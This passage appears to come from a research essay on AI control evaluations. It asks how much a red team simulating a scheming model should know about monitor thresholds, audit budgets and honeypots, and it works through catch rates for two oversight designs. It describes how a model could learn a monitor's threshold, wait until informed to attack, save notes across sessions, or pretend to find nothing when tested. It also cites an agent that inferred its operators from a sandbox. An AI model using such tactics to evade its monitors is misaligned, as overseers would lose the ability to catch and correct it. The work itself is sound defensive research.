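Shannon did allow uncertainty about the system itself to count as part of the key. On that view, a fixed threshold is a weak key. A cipher that swaps each letter of the alphabet for another has about 4 × 10²⁶ possible keys, yet Shannon calculated that about 30 letters of enciphered English are normally enough to leave only one plausible solution. A monitor that scores actions from 1 to 10 has only ten possible thresholds, so a model that sees which actions get blocked might not need long to find the right one. If the model knows both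 the audit budget and how honest work scores, only one threshold is possible, and Shannon pointed out that a system with a single possible key has no secrecy.

In control evaluations, Kerckhoffs's principle is more useful for comparing designs than as a pass mark. Cryptographers can insist on it because they have ciphers that stay secure when everyone knows how they work, but overseers can't assume the same of a monitor. A monitor that still catches 27% of attacks after the red team learns about it is better than none, and an evaluator who rejected every design whose catch rate fell might have nothing left to approve.

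### The case for realistic grants

Giving the red team too much knowledge can make sound oversight look unsafe. For example, random audits look useless if the red team knows which actions will go unaudited, but no deployed model could know this if overseers pick the actions to audit only after it has acted.

Giving the red team unrealistic knowledge can also lead a company to spend its audit budget badly. In the worked example, where knowing the threshold cut the catch rate from 37% to 27%, the company would need about 214 audits a week instead of 100 to get back to 37%. If the deployed model has no way to learn the threshold, the true catch rate was already 37%. The extra audits would raise it to 49%, but the company might have gained more by spending the money on a better monitor.

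*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes a similar argument about software that detects network intrusions. Some defences assume that attackers can see inside the detection model and calculate how each change to their traffic would alter its output. According to the paper, real attackers don't have that access, and most of these defences take a lot of resources and achieve little.

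Giving the red team knowledge that no real model would have can also lead a company to choose the wrong oversight design. The company might reject a design that works very well while its details stay secret, and choose one that works less well in practice but loses less effectiveness when the red team knows everything.

### How penetration testers choose

Companies hire penetration testers to attack their computer systems and find weaknesses. In a black-box test, the testers get no inside information. In a white-box test, they get full details of the system. In a grey-box test, they get something in between, such as an ordinary user's account and some documentation.

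*Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008), from the US standards agency NIST, bases the choice on the attacker's position. In external tests, the testers start outside the network and search public sources, while in internal tests they play an insider or somebody who has already broken in. Internal testers usually get a general user's access and the information that users with similar privileges would have, but they can get as much access as a system administrator if the goals of the test require it.

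Control evaluators could start from the same rule and give the red team whatever the deployed model could access. A model that answers customers' questions might have only its instructions and public documents. A coding agent that can read all of a company's code could also read the monitoring system's code, if the company keeps it in the same place. The red team standing in for that agent should then get that code too.

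Testers can't forget what they have learned, so if the same people will run both an external and an internal test, the external test usually comes first. Scarfone and colleagues warn that inside information would otherwise make the external test less valid. Human red teams in control evaluations should likewise begin with the condition in which they know least, or the evaluator should use a different team for each condition. If the red team is a model, the evaluator can start each condition with a fresh copy.

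What the defenders know also affects the result. In a covert test, senior managers know about the attack but the IT staff don't. Covert tests take longer and cost more, but they give a better picture of everyday security because the staff aren't on alert. If a company tells its auditors that a red team will be active this week, the auditors may read more carefully than usual, which would make measured safety too high. An evaluator should therefore report what both the auditors and the red team knew.

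### The dispute over realistic attackers

Researchers who study attacks on machine-learning systems disagree about how much knowledge to give the attacker. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry and concluded that research often assumes the attacker has too much access. For example, many studies of evasion, in which an attacker alters an input so that a model misclassifies it, assume that the attacker has access to the model itself. Only 4.1% of respondents gave outsiders both this access and the ability to submit inputs. Attacks that don't need access to the model itself were possible in 34.6% of cases.

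Respondents also tended to allow either fewer than 100 queries or an unlimited number. Of 11 papers on evasion without access to the model, eight needed between 100 and 1,000 queries, but only 4.8% of respondents set a limit in that range. The attacks should also work on the roughly 24% of systems that allow more than 1,000 queries, so they aren't unrealistic. But a control evaluator who plans to give the red team 500 queries to a copy of the monitor should ask whether the deployed model would instead have none or an unlimited number.

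Grosse and colleagues' figures are about outsiders. A model working inside an AI company is more like an employee, so the 4.1% is weak evidence of how often such a model could get hold of its monitor. Grosse and colleagues also found that all six types of attack they covered were possible in practice.

Many academic attacks rely on gradients, which show how small changes to an input would change a model's output. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) searched a public database of AI incidents and found none in which an attacker had used gradients. They also examined data from a security company on some 9,000 webpages that its phishing detector could not classify confidently in July 2022. Most of these pages were unlike anything in the detector's training data, and a small sample of the rest used tricks that are decades old.

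Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that a defence can be valuable even if it works only against attackers with limited knowledge, because such attackers are more common. They add that they can't yet prove that real attackers don't use gradients.

On the other side, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) argues that a defence has to withstand future attacks as well as existing ones. The paper examined nine defences accepted that year at a leading machine-learning conference, and seven failed against attacks designed to exploit their weaknesses. A defence can therefore look strong only because nobody who understands it well has attacked it yet.

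The same disagreement exists in AI control. Researchers have often given the red team extensive knowledge to be conservative, as in the experiment that *AI Control Needs Redteaming* describes, but others consider some of that knowledge unrealistic.

The case for realism depends on records of real attacks, so it is weaker in AI control than in ordinary security. Scarfone and colleagues note that testers who want to imitate a specific adversary need data about the threat. Apruzzese and colleagues had thousands of real phishing pages to draw on, but control evaluators have no comparable collection of attacks by scheming models, so they can't estimate from experience what such a model usually knows.

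Apruzzese and colleagues argue that real attackers choose the method that takes the fewest resources and still works, which for a phisher may be an old trick. But a capable model might need little effort to study its monitor in detail. An evaluator with no evidence about whether the model knows something is therefore safer assuming that it does.

### Choosing between two designs

An example with invented figures shows how much this assumption can matter. Design A catches 99% of attacks by a red team that doesn't know how the oversight works, but only 60% by one that does. Design B catches 90% and 85%. If q is the chance that an attacker is informed, the expected catch rates are

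A: 0.99 − 0.39q

B: 0.90 − 0.05q.

These are equal when q = 0.09/0.34, or about 26%. Above that, B is better.

| Chance that the attacker is informed | Design A catches | Design B catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99.0% | 90.0% |
| 10% | 95.1% | 89.5% |
| 26.5% | 88.7% | 88.7% |
| 50% | 79.5% | 87.5% |
| 100% | 60.0% | 85.0% |

An evaluator who tested only an uninformed red team would choose A, and one who tested only an informed red team would choose B. Either choice could be a mistake, depending on how many attackers are informed. If 5% are informed, B misses about 10% of attacks and A misses 3%. If 80% are informed, A misses 32% and B misses 14%. A developer with no idea how likely the model is to be informed has some reason to prefer B, because B is at most nine percentage points worse than A, while A can be 25 points worse than B.

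The 26% is the share of attacks that are informed, which may be much higher than the share of sessions in which the model is informed. Suppose a model learns the threshold in one session in ten. If it attacks equally often whether or not it knows the threshold, 10% of its attacks are informed, and A is better. If it attacks only when it knows the threshold, all of its attacks are informed, and B is better. The case for telling the red team more is therefore stronger when the model is patient enough to wait until it knows the threshold.

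The break-even point is also uncertain because evaluators have to estimate all four catch rates. With 300 independent attempts for each rate, the 95% confidence interval for the break-even point would run from about 17% to 36%. A developer can still choose confidently if they think the chance is 5% or 60%, but not if they think it is 25%.

### State each grant

An evaluator should write down exactly what the red team knew. Labels such as "grey-box" aren't enough, because researchers use terms for attackers inconsistently, as Apruzzese and colleagues complain. A more useful statement might be: "The red team knew which model scores the actions and that people audit the highest-scoring 1%. It did not know the threshold or the monitor's instructions. It saw which actions the monitor blocked, but not which ones people audited."

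The statement should also cover the red team's time, skill and number of attempts. Apruzzese and colleagues describe a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winners needed 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-place team needed 608 and submitted first. Somebody who counted only queries would think the winners' attack took less effort, although it may have taken much longer to prepare.

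### Find evidence for each secret

The evaluator should withhold information from the red team only if there is reason to think the deployed model won't know it either. The evaluator can check whether the information appears in published reports, in files the model can open, or in messages it receives when the monitor blocks an action. It isn't enough that nobody meant to tell the model. AISI ran an AI agent in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, and took measures to keep the agent from learning about its surroundings. The agent still identified AISI by name, inferred who one of the operators was, and reconstructed a timeline of some of AISI's research.

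The evaluator can check this more directly by putting a model in a copy of the deployment environment and instructing it to find the secret. If ten independent searches all fail, the evaluator can be 95% confident that the chance of success is below about 26%, which would be just enough to justify design A in the example. If 50 searches fail, the limit falls to about 6%.

Each search should run for as long as the model could retain what it learns. A model that can save notes between sessions has to succeed only once. If it has a 5% chance of finding the threshold in any one session, it has a 64% chance of finding it at least once in 20 sessions. The searching model also has to be as capable as the deployed one and make a real effort. If the evaluators use the untrusted model itself, it might pretend to find nothing.

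If the evaluator can't find good evidence that something will stay secret, the red team should know it. The main exception is the result of a random draw, as long as the overseers actually draw at random and the model has no access to the draw.

### Vary one grant at a time

Each comparison should change only one thing the red team knows. The suspicion threshold, the audit budget, the monitor's identity and the honeypot frequency can each be known or unknown, which makes 16 possible conditions.

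If the aim is to measure each grant's average effect, testing all 16 conditions takes 688 attempts, or 43 per condition. This is enough because, for any one grant, the red team has the knowledge in 344 attempts and lacks it in the other 344. Using the earlier figure of about 340 attempts for every condition, which is enough to detect a fall from 37% to 27%, would bring the total to about 5,440.

However, an average can hide important combinations. For example, a red team that knows the threshold and has a copy of the monitor can check its drafts against the threshold in advance. An evaluator who tested each grant only on its own would miss this combined effect.

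If 16 conditions are too many, ten would cover the most important comparisons. The evaluator can start with a red team that knows nothing and grant each piece of knowledge on its own, then start with one that knows everything and withhold each piece on its own. The second set of comparisons is closer to Kerckhoffs's principle because it measures how much one secret adds when the attacker knows everything else.

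The red team should also have the same time and resources in every condition, because *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators* (2026) found that one monitor's measured miss rate was far higher when the attacks were better prepared.

### Report the range

The evaluator should report the highest and lowest catch rates, what the red team knew in each case, and the catch rate when the red team is given the knowledge that best matches the evidence. A single average can mislead. If there is a 10% chance that design A's secrets have leaked, its expected catch rate is about 95%, but its actual catch rate is 60% if they have leaked and 99% if they have not.

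The range also shows whether the developer needs to rely on secrecy. Suppose the developer will deploy the model only if the overseers would catch at least 80% of attacks. Design B meets that standard even against an informed red team, so the developer doesn't have to show that anything will stay secret. Design A meets it only if its secrets are kept, so the developer's safety case would have to include evidence that they will be.

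### Decide when each assumption ends

Evidence that a model doesn't know something can go out of date, so the evaluator should specify in advance which events would invalidate each assumption. These include a leak, giving the model web access or longer-lasting memory, publishing a report on the monitoring, and replacing the untrusted model with a new one, which may be more capable or have trained on more recent text.

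The developer should also decide beforehand how to respond to each of these events. If design A's threshold leaks, the developer should treat the design's catch rate as 60% from that day until it changes the threshold and retests the system. In the meantime, it might switch to design B or restrict what the model can do.

Some leaks will go unnoticed, so each assumption should also have an expiry date. Suppose design A's secrets have a 2% chance of leaking each week, and the developer wouldn't notice. The chance that they have leaked passes the break-even point of 26% in the 16th week, so before then the developer should replace the secrets, find new evidence that they are safe or switch to design B. If it had to keep one design and the same secrets for a whole year, it should choose B from the start, because B would catch an average of 88% of attacks over the year and A 84%.
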